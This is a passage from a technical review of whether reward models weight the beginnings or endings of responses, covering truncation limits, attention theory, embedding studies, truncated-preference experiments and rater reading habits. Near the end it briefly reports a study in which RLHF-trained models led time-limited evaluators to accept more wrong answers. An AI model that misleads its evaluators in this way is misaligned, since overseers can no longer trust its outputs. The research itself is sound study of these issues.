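- "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" lost points after "Rome" and recovered some of them once the nickname proved correct.
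- "Rome, also known as The City of Love" lost points, because that nickname is wrong.
- "Rome, GA" lost points too, since it names a city in the US state of Georgia.

The two answers with nicknames are identical up to "The", so with causal attention their running scores up to there must be too. Any early drop on "also known as" is therefore the same in the true answer and the false one, and can't be a penalty for an error that has not yet appeared. "Rome" alone scored higher than the full true answer, so the suffix lowered the score overall despite the later gain.

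#### A forecast can favour the opening without any extra weight there

TCRM differences measure how much each token changes the forecast, so they are evidence for the prediction claim. In the earlier example, a scorer counts only the second half of a response, and the quality of the two halves correlates at 0.9. If quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0, the ideal forecast at halfway is 0.9 times the quality of the first half. When both halves have a quality of 2, the running score reaches 1.8 by halfway and gains 0.2 after that. Ninety percent of the score seems to come from the first half, although changing only that half would not change the final score.

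Nikulkov's examples show that TCRM can locate errors. In a list of Fibonacci numbers, for instance, the running score dropped sharply at a 10 that should have been an 8. He didn't test whether the same error lowers the score more at one position than at another, or whether TCRM reduces that difference. TCRM also trains a new model, so its token-by-token scores may not show how a standard reward model reaches its score.

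### Scoring each segment

Another approach builds the final score from separate scores for parts of the response. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, an early example from 2023, used labels that marked which sentence was false or which part of a sentence was irrelevant. These labels locate a flaw directly, but people have to supply them.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, avoid this cost by training on ordinary preference pairs. Their model gives a reward to each semantically complete segment, usually a short run of tokens. They report competitive results on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, but these benchmarks rate the chatbots trained with the rewards, so they can't show whether the reward model has a position effect.

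Some scorers add up one term for each token. Nikulkov compared TCRM with a scorer of this kind, which defines the reward as the logarithm of the ratio between the probability a trained language model gives the response and the probability a reference model gives it. This scorer reached 74 to 80% accuracy from the first half of a response, depending on the model, but its accuracy on complete responses was 6 to 11 points lower than that of a standard reward model.

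Adding up segment scores removes position effects only if the model scores each segment without the rest of the response. The total is then the same in any order, but the model misses steps in the wrong order and contradictions between segments. A plain sum can also favour length. Ten mediocre segments worth 0.5 each total 5, more than the 4 from four excellent segments worth 1 each.

If the model reads the earlier text when it scores a segment, position can matter again. Suppose a false statement lowers its own segment's score by 1 and every later segment's score by 0.1. In a response with ten segments, the error lowers the total score by 1.9 if it is in the first segment and by 1.0 if it is in the last, even though the sum weights every segment equally. A planted-error test could separate the drop in the error's own segment from the drop in later segments, because the tester can compare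 the true and false copies segment by segment.

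## What architecture and input limits contribute

A score can depend on position because part of the response never reaches the model. Scoring software often sets a maximum number of tokens and drops whatever exceeds it. Almost all reward models are transformers, a type of neural network whose design can give some positions more influence than others even when the whole response fits.

### Text that never reaches the model

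If a reward model has an input limit of 2,048 tokens, a 50-token prompt and a 3,000-token response exceed it by 1,002 tokens, which the software has to drop. If it cuts on the right, the model loses the last third of the response. If it cuts on the left, the model loses the whole prompt and the first 952 tokens of the response, so it scores an answer without the question.

The example code for two older reward models, berkeley-nest's *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* (built on Llama 2) and Nexusflow's *Starling-RM-34B*, truncates input from the left, keeping only the last 2,048 tokens. In a planted-error test on long responses, either model would miss the earliest errors and so appear to give extra weight to endings. Anyone repeating Huang and colleagues' test, in which a scalar model caught late errors more reliably, should therefore check the token limit first.

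Truncating text on the right can also disrupt how the software reads the score. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a reward model for which truncation removed the end-of-sequence marker along with the text. The standard scoring code uses that marker to locate the score, so without it the code may read the score from the wrong position. RewardBench's scoring tool now leaves truncation disabled. The scoring step in distilabel, Argilla's library for building datasets, also truncates nothing by default.

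Limits can apply during training too. The reward trainer in TRL, a common training library, has a default maximum of 1,024 tokens and, according to its documentation, leaves out any preference pair in which either text is longer. A reward model trained this way may later accept a 3,000-token response, but its reward training included no examples of how to weigh text beyond token 1,024.

A hidden limit is easy to detect because changing the text beyond it has no effect on the score. The tester replaces everything after token p with unrelated text of the same length and scores the response again. If the score is exactly the same, the model probably received none of the replaced text. By halving the search range each time, the tester can find the limit in an 8,000-token response with about 13 scores. For a left-side cut, the tester replaces everything before token p instead. The replacement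 must be the same length because an extra sentence near the start would push other text past a right-side limit.

This test requires that the same text get the same score each time, but batching can change scores. Interconnects found that one reward model's accuracy on 985 pairs rose from 76.4% to 77.6% when the software scored 20 texts at a time instead of one. A DeBERTa model gave five copies of the same text scores from −1.98 to −2.74 within a single batch. The tester should therefore score texts one at a time and check that an unedited text gets the same score twice. Rounding can also hide a small effect. Nexusflow's code uses a 16-bit number format in which values between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart. Replacing long stretches of text makes it less likely that rounding will hide the effect.

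### Why early tokens gain influence with depth

When the whole response fits within the input limit, the causal mask affects how much each token contributes to the score. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats each attention layer as a mixing step, in which a token's new state is a weighted average of the states at its own and earlier positions. Multiplying these weights through the layers gives each original token's share of the final state.

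Suppose there are three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can access. Token 1 can use only itself, token 2 takes half from each of the first two, and token 3 takes a third from each of the three. After one layer, the three tokens have equal shares of the state at token 3. In the second layer, token 3 again takes a third from each position, but the state at position 2 is now half token 1, and the state at position 3 is one third token 1. The shares become

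token 1: 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 11/18, or 61%

token 2: 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 5/18, or 28%

token 3: 1/3 · 1/3 = 2/18, or 11%.

Token 3 never paid extra attention to token 1. Token 1 gained because it also reaches token 3 through the other positions.

Wu and colleagues prove that as the number of layers grows without limit, the first token's share approaches 100% and every other token's share falls at least exponentially. Their model contains only attention. They assume that the matrices used to compute attention scores are bounded in size, which keeps every attention weight above zero, and that the matrices applied to the mixed states have a bounded product. Restricting each token's attention to its nearest neighbours slows this convergence but doesn't stop it.

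In a reward model, the first token is usually a marker and the prompt comes next, so the response would have no influence on the score if the theorem's limit applied literally. The theorem is relevant to responses at realistic depths, where a response's early tokens have more routes to the last token than its later ones do.

### Why influence can gather at both ends

Position encodings, which give attention information about the order of tokens, can work in the opposite direction. ALiBi, for example, lowers the attention score by a fixed amount m for each token of distance, which multiplies the weight by e^(−m) at each step back. Most current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors used to compute attention scores by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE also favours nearby tokens, though much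 more weakly. Their main proof assumes that the model uses only the slowest rotation and that the text is short enough for this rotation to stay within half a turn, which is about 31,000 tokens at the usual setting.

For ALiBi, they find that after t + 1 layers the share of a token x places back is proportional, up to constant factors, to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx).

C(t + x, x) is the number of ways to divide the distance x among the layers. Every route covers the same total distance, so each has the same decay factor, but distant tokens have more routes. The number of routes times the decay factor is highest at x = t / (e^m − 1). With m = 0.1, this peak is about 295 tokens from the end for 32 layers and about 105 for 12 layers. Under this formula, influence falls on either side of the peak, although the constant factors could change the curve's shape.

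Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add the residual connection, which carries each token's existing state forward alongside the output of attention. They give attention a weight λ and the existing state a weight 1 − λ:

R = (1 − λ) · I + λ · A.

A holds the attention weights, and I leaves every state unchanged. The table extends the three-token example. "Decaying" means the attention weight halves with each step back.

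| Attention | λ | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Decaying | 1 | 2 | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Even | 0.5 | 2 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Decaying | 0.5 | 2 | 15% | 23% | 62% |
| Decaying | 0.5 | 4 | 32% | 30% | 38% |

The third and fifth rows are U-shaped, with the lowest share in the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove the general tendencies behind these numbers, though they don't claim that every combination of factors produces a U. Extra layers move influence towards earlier tokens, while a stronger residual connection or an encoding that favours nearby text moves it towards later ones. The proofs assume that, for any cut-off point in the text, earlier tokens give at least as large a share of their attention to the text before that point as later tokens do. In the RoPE models the researchers checked, this assumption failed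 in about 0.42% of cases, by very small amounts.

Residual connections also change the prediction that the first token eventually has all the influence. The outcome then depends on the sum of λ over all layers. Later tokens keep some influence if this sum stays bounded as layers are added, but the first token still ends up with all of it if the sum grows without limit, as it does with a constant λ of 0.5.

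To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to each input token affected the next word predicted by ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. The profiles were often U-shaped. They then estimated λ for each layer and measured the distance between the theory's profile and the measured one, where a distance of 1 means moving all the influence from one end of the text to the other. The average distance was 0.09, compared with 0.62 without residual connections. For the ALiBi models, the predicted attention weights used no information about the words. Architecture, together with the strength of attention that training produced in each layer, therefore explains much of the average profile.

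A U-shaped profile doesn't necessarily favour the beginning and end of a response, because the last token in a reward model's input is usually an end-of-sequence marker, whereas in these experiments it was ordinary text. Suppose the input is a start marker, an opening, an ending and an end marker, each one token long. With even attention, two layers and λ = 0.5, their shares of the influence are 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. The overall profile is U-shaped, but the opening has more influence than the ending. If attention instead halves with each step back, the opening has 13% and the ending 21%. The residual connection alone mainly preserves the end marker's state, so extra influence for the ending has to come from the position encoding or from what the model learned.

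Training also affected the shape in Wu and colleagues' experiments. They trained small attention-only networks to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely at every position in training, deeper networks favoured early items more, with no U shape. When the match was always first or last, networks with position encodings became better at both ends than in the middle. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy, while Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence and leave the link between the two to future work. A small share of influence, like a small attention weight, doesn't have to mean a small effect on the score.

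### Text-embedding models

Like pointwise reward models, text-embedding models compress a whole text into one output, and researchers have directly measured position effects in embedding models. Search engines use these models to turn each text into a vector, then compare texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents, or removed sentences, and compared the new embedding with the original. Changes at the start lowered similarity by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. The table shows average similarity after inserting text equal to 20% of the content.

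| Position encoding | Inserted at the start | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (a separate vector for each position) | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| RoPE | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi | 0.981 | 0.999 |

The RoPE models' gap is 15.4%, so the 12.3% is probably an average over several models.

Input limits may explain some of the difference. Lee and colleagues cut overlong texts at the end, and three of their models accepted only 512 tokens. If a document fills that limit, text inserted at the end is cut off and the similarity stays at 1, while text inserted at the start is kept and pushes the end of the document out. Both ALiBi models accepted at least 1,024 tokens, which may be one reason their gap was so small.

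A second analysis is less open to this objection. The researchers shuffled each document's sentences and estimated each sentence's weight in the document's embedding. If position had no effect, the weights should be unrelated to it. In documents of 5 to 15 sentences, many of which would fit within 512 tokens, the correlation between position and weight was about −0.20 for the absolute and RoPE models and −0.12 for the ALiBi models. Earlier sentences therefore counted for slightly more, even in random order. In documents with more than 45 sentences, the correlation was close to zero.

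Lee and colleagues suspect that cutting long texts during training caused the bias, because it left the models with fewer examples of text at later positions, but they didn't test this. In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) followed one model through its training. After ordinary language-model training, its embedding matched each tenth of a document about equally well. The preference for the beginning appeared after contrastive training, in which the model learned to match two random extracts from the same document. The extracts were equally likely to come from any part, so the task didn't favour openings. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the model learned the preference from web writers' habit of putting the main points first.

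Further training on search queries strengthened the preference. Half of the relevant passages in that data began within the first 746 characters. RepLLaMA, a search model built on Llama 2 and trained on the same data, also worked best when the researchers moved the relevant passage to the front. The first model's bias changed while its architecture stayed the same, so architecture alone can't explain the bias. But that model uses bidirectional attention, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a causal mask.

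*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compared the embedding of a full text with the embeddings of its beginning, middle and end. It also tested how well models found a passage depending on which part contained the answer to a question. The table shows results on educational web pages, with retrieval quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Similarity to full text: beginning / middle / end | Retrieval: beginning / middle / end |
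|---|---|---|
| bge-m3 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 88.64 / 84.75 / 80.35 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.90 / 0.74 / 0.78 | 86.09 / 83.84 / 82.09 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.78 | 87.45 / 84.92 / 81.79 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.84 / 0.74 / 0.77 | 87.35 / 88.39 / 88.10 |

All four embeddings were most similar to the beginning of the text, but NV-Embed-v2 retrieved answers slightly better from the end than from the beginning. High similarity to the opening therefore does not prove that a model neglects the rest. An opening often introduces the topic of the whole text, so even an embedding that weighted every sentence equally might resemble it most.

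### Why the results may not carry over to reward models

The same paper found almost no position effect in rerankers, which read a query and a text together and return one number for the pair. One built on the Gemma language model scored 95.56 when the answer was at the beginning, 95.73 in the middle and 95.46 at the end. In their input and output, rerankers resemble reward models more than embedding models do. But a reranker can succeed by finding one relevant passage, and the query indicates what to look for. A reward model has to judge a whole response, including errors that the prompt gives no hint of.

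Embedding models are also trained to match texts that belong together, and an opening that names the topic may be enough for that. A reward model learns whatever separates chosen from rejected responses, which may appear early or late depending on the data. Cosine similarity falls when an edit moves the embedding in almost any direction, while a reward model's score changes only if the edit affects the features its scoring head uses. A meaningless paragraph at the start could therefore change the last hidden state considerably but the score very little.

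Coelho and colleagues' approach could separate the effects of architecture and earlier training from those of reward training. A tester would make the same edit at several positions in the response and measure how far each edit moves the last token's hidden state, first in the original language model and then in the reward model built from it. If the pattern across positions differed between the two models, reward training would be the cause.

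## What the preference data contribute

A reward model's architecture affects how easily each part of a response can influence the score, but the model learns from its training pairs which differences to reward. If the openings are enough to tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones, the loss is already low, and using the rest of the text can lower it only slightly.

A small example shows by how much. Suppose the chosen response has the better opening in 95% of training pairs and, independently, the better ending in 75%. Let a be +1 if the chosen response has the better opening and −1 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for the ending. The scorer's margin is

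m = w_open · a + w_end · b.

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when w_open = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and w_end = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. The table gives the lowest average loss for scorers that use different parts of the response.

| Parts used | Lowest loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.693 | 50% |
| Ending only | 0.562 | 75% |
| Opening only | 0.199 | 95% |
| Both | 0.173 | 95% |

Using the ending alone lowers the loss by 0.131, but adding it to a scorer that already uses the opening lowers the loss by only 0.026. The best scorer still gives the ending more than a third of the opening's weight. This doesn't change its accuracy, because the opening always outweighs the ending when the two disagree, so the scorer picks the same winner as one that ignores endings.

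If the better opening and the better ending always occurred together, the loss would be the same for any weights with the same sum. The split between the two weights would then depend on which part was easier to learn from, on the architecture and on the starting weights. The same arithmetic would give endings more weight if they were the more reliable guide.

### Reward models trained on the beginnings of responses

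Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between chosen and rejected responses lies mostly in the early tokens. Their example is a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Each response answers it in the first sentence, which is enough to tell the right response from the wrong one.

Both responses in every training pair were cut to the first 50, 40, 33 or 25% of their tokens, and a separate reward model was trained on each version, starting from gemma-2b-it, a small language model from Google. The models were then tested on RewardBench, apparently with its responses left whole. Three of the four training datasets contain mostly machine-written responses. The fourth, SHP, has human-written responses and human preferences, and was added to check whether the pattern came from the way language models generate text. The table shows total accuracy.

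| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Training on the first half lowered performance by at most 0.64 points, and with RLHFlow it raised performance by more than six points. Qi and colleagues conclude that the early signal is not solely a product of machine-written text, because it also appears with SHP.

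The totals hide large changes, however. These are the results by category for the models trained on Skywork data:

| RewardBench category | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.7% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.4% | 71.1% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Safety | 82.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| Reasoning | 70.4% | 77.7% | 81.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |

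At half length, Chat fell by more than seven points and Reasoning rose by about as much, so the total hardly moved. Safety barely changed even at a quarter of the length, perhaps because a response usually refuses or complies in its first sentence. The gain with RLHFlow data also came from one category, Reasoning, which rose from 59.8 to 83.7%, while the other three changed by no more than 2.5 points. With SHP, accuracy on Reasoning stayed between 54 and 56% at every length. This is so close to guessing that truncation could hardly lower it, so this part of the SHP result is little evidence of where the signal is.

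Qi and colleagues also used the truncated Skywork pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often GPT-4o preferred the chatbot's answers to a fixed set of baseline answers, correcting for length. This win rate rose from 21.5% before training to 24.9% after training on full responses and 25.2% after training on first halves. Training on first quarters did not improve it (21.1%).

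### What equal accuracy leaves open

These results support a modest version of the data claim, that the first half of a response often carries enough information to train a reward model about as well as the whole response does. They don't show that a model trained on full responses ignores the second half. In the example at the start of this section, a scorer that used only openings had the same accuracy as one that gave endings considerable weight.

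The models trained on truncated text may not even rely on the openings of full responses. The score comes from the last token, which was at the end of the first half in training but is at the end of the whole response in testing. If a model had learned to give more weight to text near the last token, it would judge a full response mainly by its ending.

Qi and colleagues don't report an obvious control, which is to train on only the last half of each response. If those models did equally well, the signal would be present throughout the text rather than concentrated in the opening. *ConfPO* (2025) shows that a subset of tokens chosen without regard to position can also be enough. Preference training only on tokens the language model gave low probability produced better chatbots than training on all tokens. Training only on high-probability tokens reached a similar accuracy on preference pairs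 but didn't improve the chatbot, which is another reason to interpret equal accuracies cautiously.

Like prefix truncation, cutting by percentage preserves differences in length, so a model can still learn to prefer the longer text. This matters because *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that RLHF relies to a surprising extent on making responses longer.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained separate models on UltraFeedback to judge helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. The results allow a rough check of whether openings carry more than their share of a response's quality. The "even spread" row below gives the expected accuracy if quality were spread evenly over ten segments with a correlation of 0.5 between them, as in the baseline for prefix truncation. It assumes enough label noise to keep accuracy on full responses at 88%.

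| | Full | First 50% | First 40% | First 30% | First 20% | First 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, average of four tasks | 88.0% | 88.3% | 87.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 70.5% |
| Even spread | 88.0% | 84.9% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% |

The measured figures are about three points above the baseline from 30 to 50% and almost four points below it at 10%. If the correlation is 0.8, the baseline at 50% rises to 87.1%, which removes most of the advantage there. So the curve is not clear evidence that quality differences are concentrated in the openings. The comparison is fair only if the test responses were cut to the same length as the training responses. The caption of the results table suggests they were, but the text mentions only truncated training data.

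Model size matters too, since a 2B model may fail to learn from subtle differences late in a response that a larger model would use. Qi and colleagues' model may also have learned much less than it could have. Their best total was 76.35%, while GRM, another 2B reward model, was right on about 90% of the RewardBench pairs in Shinoda and colleagues' length experiment.

RewardBench consists largely of short responses. Half of a 300-token answer may contain the verdict and the main reason for it, but a 6,000-token report cut in half loses whole sections.

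Qi and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. With Skywork data, accuracy on Reasoning fell from 81.0% at 40% of the length to 70.6% at 33%, then rose to 74.5% at 25%. A smooth loss of information wouldn't produce this pattern, so some of the differences between columns are probably due to chance in training. In the workshop version of the paper, Qi and colleagues accept that their results may have other explanations, including that DPO itself may be poor at learning preferences beyond the first tokens.

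### An experiment to settle the conflict

Huang and colleagues found that a scalar model caught late errors more reliably. They suggest that training pairs teach models to attend to later text because both responses follow the same prompt. Qi and colleagues' account predicts the opposite. The conflict is sharper because Qi and colleagues truncated the same set of about 80,000 pairs that Skywork used to train the model Huang and colleagues tested. The openings of those pairs were enough to train a small scorer, yet a larger model trained on the full text did better with late errors.

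Both findings can be true if the pairs contain useful differences throughout the responses and something else, such as the position encoding, leads the model to weight one end of the response more heavily. To find out what the data contribute, a researcher would have to control where the differences occur.

A researcher could do this with lists of ten interchangeable tips. In each pair, the rejected response would be a copy of the chosen one with a single damaged tip. The damaged tip would always be among the first three in one dataset, always among the last three in another, and equally often at every position in a third. The researcher would train the same language model on each dataset, with several random seeds, and measure how much planted errors lower the score at each position.

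If the model trained on early damage penalised early errors more, and the model trained on late damage penalised late errors more, the data would be shaping the weights. If all three models favoured the same end, the cause would more likely be the architecture or earlier training. A researcher could also use the third dataset to test Huang and colleagues' explanation directly, by training one model with prompts of 50 tokens and another with prompts of 2,000. If a shared prompt teaches a model to attend to later text, the longer prompts should increase the late advantage.

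### Where human raters look

Human raters could put a position effect into the labels by reading some parts of a response more carefully than others. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that a reward model learns which response a person preferred but not how the person read it.

Suppose a flaw in the ending would lead 90% of careful readers to prefer the other response. If 40% of raters stop before they reach the flaw and choose at random, the share of all raters who prefer the other response falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 points to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. The reward model would learn less than half of the careful readers' penalty.

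Raters seem to skip the ends of responses. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs, so that 300 raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. The raters seldom skipped words at the beginning of a response and skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. The researchers suspect that raters often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it.

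Raters skipped text even though the responses averaged only about 136 words, far shorter than a report. They had to move a mouse to reveal the text, which takes more effort than ordinary reading and may have increased the skipping. Raters who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed (58% and 57%), so skipping didn't make the labels noticeably less consistent. But raters who all miss the same late error will agree and still be wrong.

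In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to estimate where people looked while asking chatbots about topics of their choice. On average, people paid more attention to early text. They reached the end of short responses quickly and reread them, but with longer responses they spent more of their time on the early part.

The pattern changed when two responses appeared side by side. People concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines in the left-hand one. Individuals also differed a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some turned back partway through, and some barely read the response.

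Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used laboratory eye-tracking equipment to record 24 people reading responses of about 58 words. The readers spent slightly longer per word on the rejected responses, which complicates the idea that people lose interest in bad ones. The responses were so short that readers may have had no reason to stop early, and they may have looked longer at whatever seemed wrong.

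Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also compared people's reading times with the attention weights of language models. The weights of an ordinary Llama 3.1 model generally matched the reading times better than those of a reward model built from it. This comparison gives no evidence that preference training teaches a model to attend where people look, though attention weights are a poor guide to what affects the score.

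*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a rater who is short of time or attention in effect sees only part of the response. The paper also cites a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. None of this evidence shows that late errors affect labels less than equally serious early ones. Human reading habits also can't directly explain Qi and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 labeled that dataset.

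### What optimisation does to later text

If a reward model did grade only the opening, training a policy against it would leave the rest of the response largely unsupervised. In RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the ideal result has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Here π_ref is the starting policy, π* is the best policy for this reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward r depends only on the opening, the exponential factor is the same for every ending that could follow a given opening. It therefore cancels from the probability of the ending:

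π*(ending | opening, x) = π_ref(ending | opening, x).

The trained policy would choose better openings and continue each one exactly as before. Later text could still improve, because good openings tend to lead to good continuations, but errors that don't depend on the opening would stay just as common.

*S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that the single reward at the end of a response shifts the probabilities of most tokens in the same direction. A false statement in the last paragraph is then reinforced along with a good first sentence. These accidental effects on the ending average out over many samples, but some may remain after a limited training run. The same weights also produce every part of the response, so training on openings can change the endings.

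Qi and colleagues looked for this kind of early concentration in a Llama 3 policy trained with DPO. At each token, they measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the trained policy and those of the model it started from. The divergence was highest in the first tokens and then fell. They also generated responses by sampling only the first t tokens from the trained policy and the rest from the starting model. For a given total divergence, these responses earned more reward than responses sampled from a blend of the two models at every token.

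That hybrid has exactly the form of the ideal policy for a reward that depends only on the opening, but the result does not prove that the reward comes from there. A scorer that reads only the ending can produce the same pattern. Suppose a response opens with "Yes" or "No", its last sentence always repeats the verdict, and the scorer reads only that sentence and rewards "yes". If the starting policy says "Yes" half the time and the ideal policy says it 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 at the first word and zero at every later word. Using the trained policy for only the first word would earn the full reward.

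In their other test, Qi and colleagues scored truncated responses with the policy's own implicit reward, the log-ratio of probabilities that Nikulkov also tested. Even a short prefix was often enough to identify the preferred response in both the Skywork and SHP data. Accuracy rose with longer prefixes, though, so the later text still added information.

Work on safety training, which teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests, describes a similar concentration. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that current methods mainly change the probabilities of a response's first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this happens because, once a response has begun as a refusal, the language model already gives a high probability to the rest of the refusal, so training on the later tokens changes the model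 little. This explanation doesn't involve a reward model's weights.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that training on text in order produces stronger updates at early positions, in supervised fine-tuning as well as in RLHF and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example responses and uses no reward model. So if a policy's behaviour changes mainly in its first tokens, that is weak evidence that a reward model's score depended on the opening.

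Late text can also carry information that the policy's behaviour doesn't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmful content in a model's hidden states grew stronger as a response went on. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn made these signs easy to detect.

Human evaluation can miss a decline in quality after training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They made more mistakes judging responses from after RLHF than from before it, and in particular accepted more wrong ones. The experiment didn't examine where in the responses the errors were.

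No published study appears to have trained a policy against a scorer known to favour openings and then measured what happened to the later text. A researcher could use the models from the ten-tip experiment as scorers, train one policy against each, and count the errors in the first and last fifths of its responses before and after training. Because a better opening alone can improve the ending, the researcher should also have both versions of each policy continue the same fixed openings. Any difference between those continuations would come from a change in how the policy writes later text.
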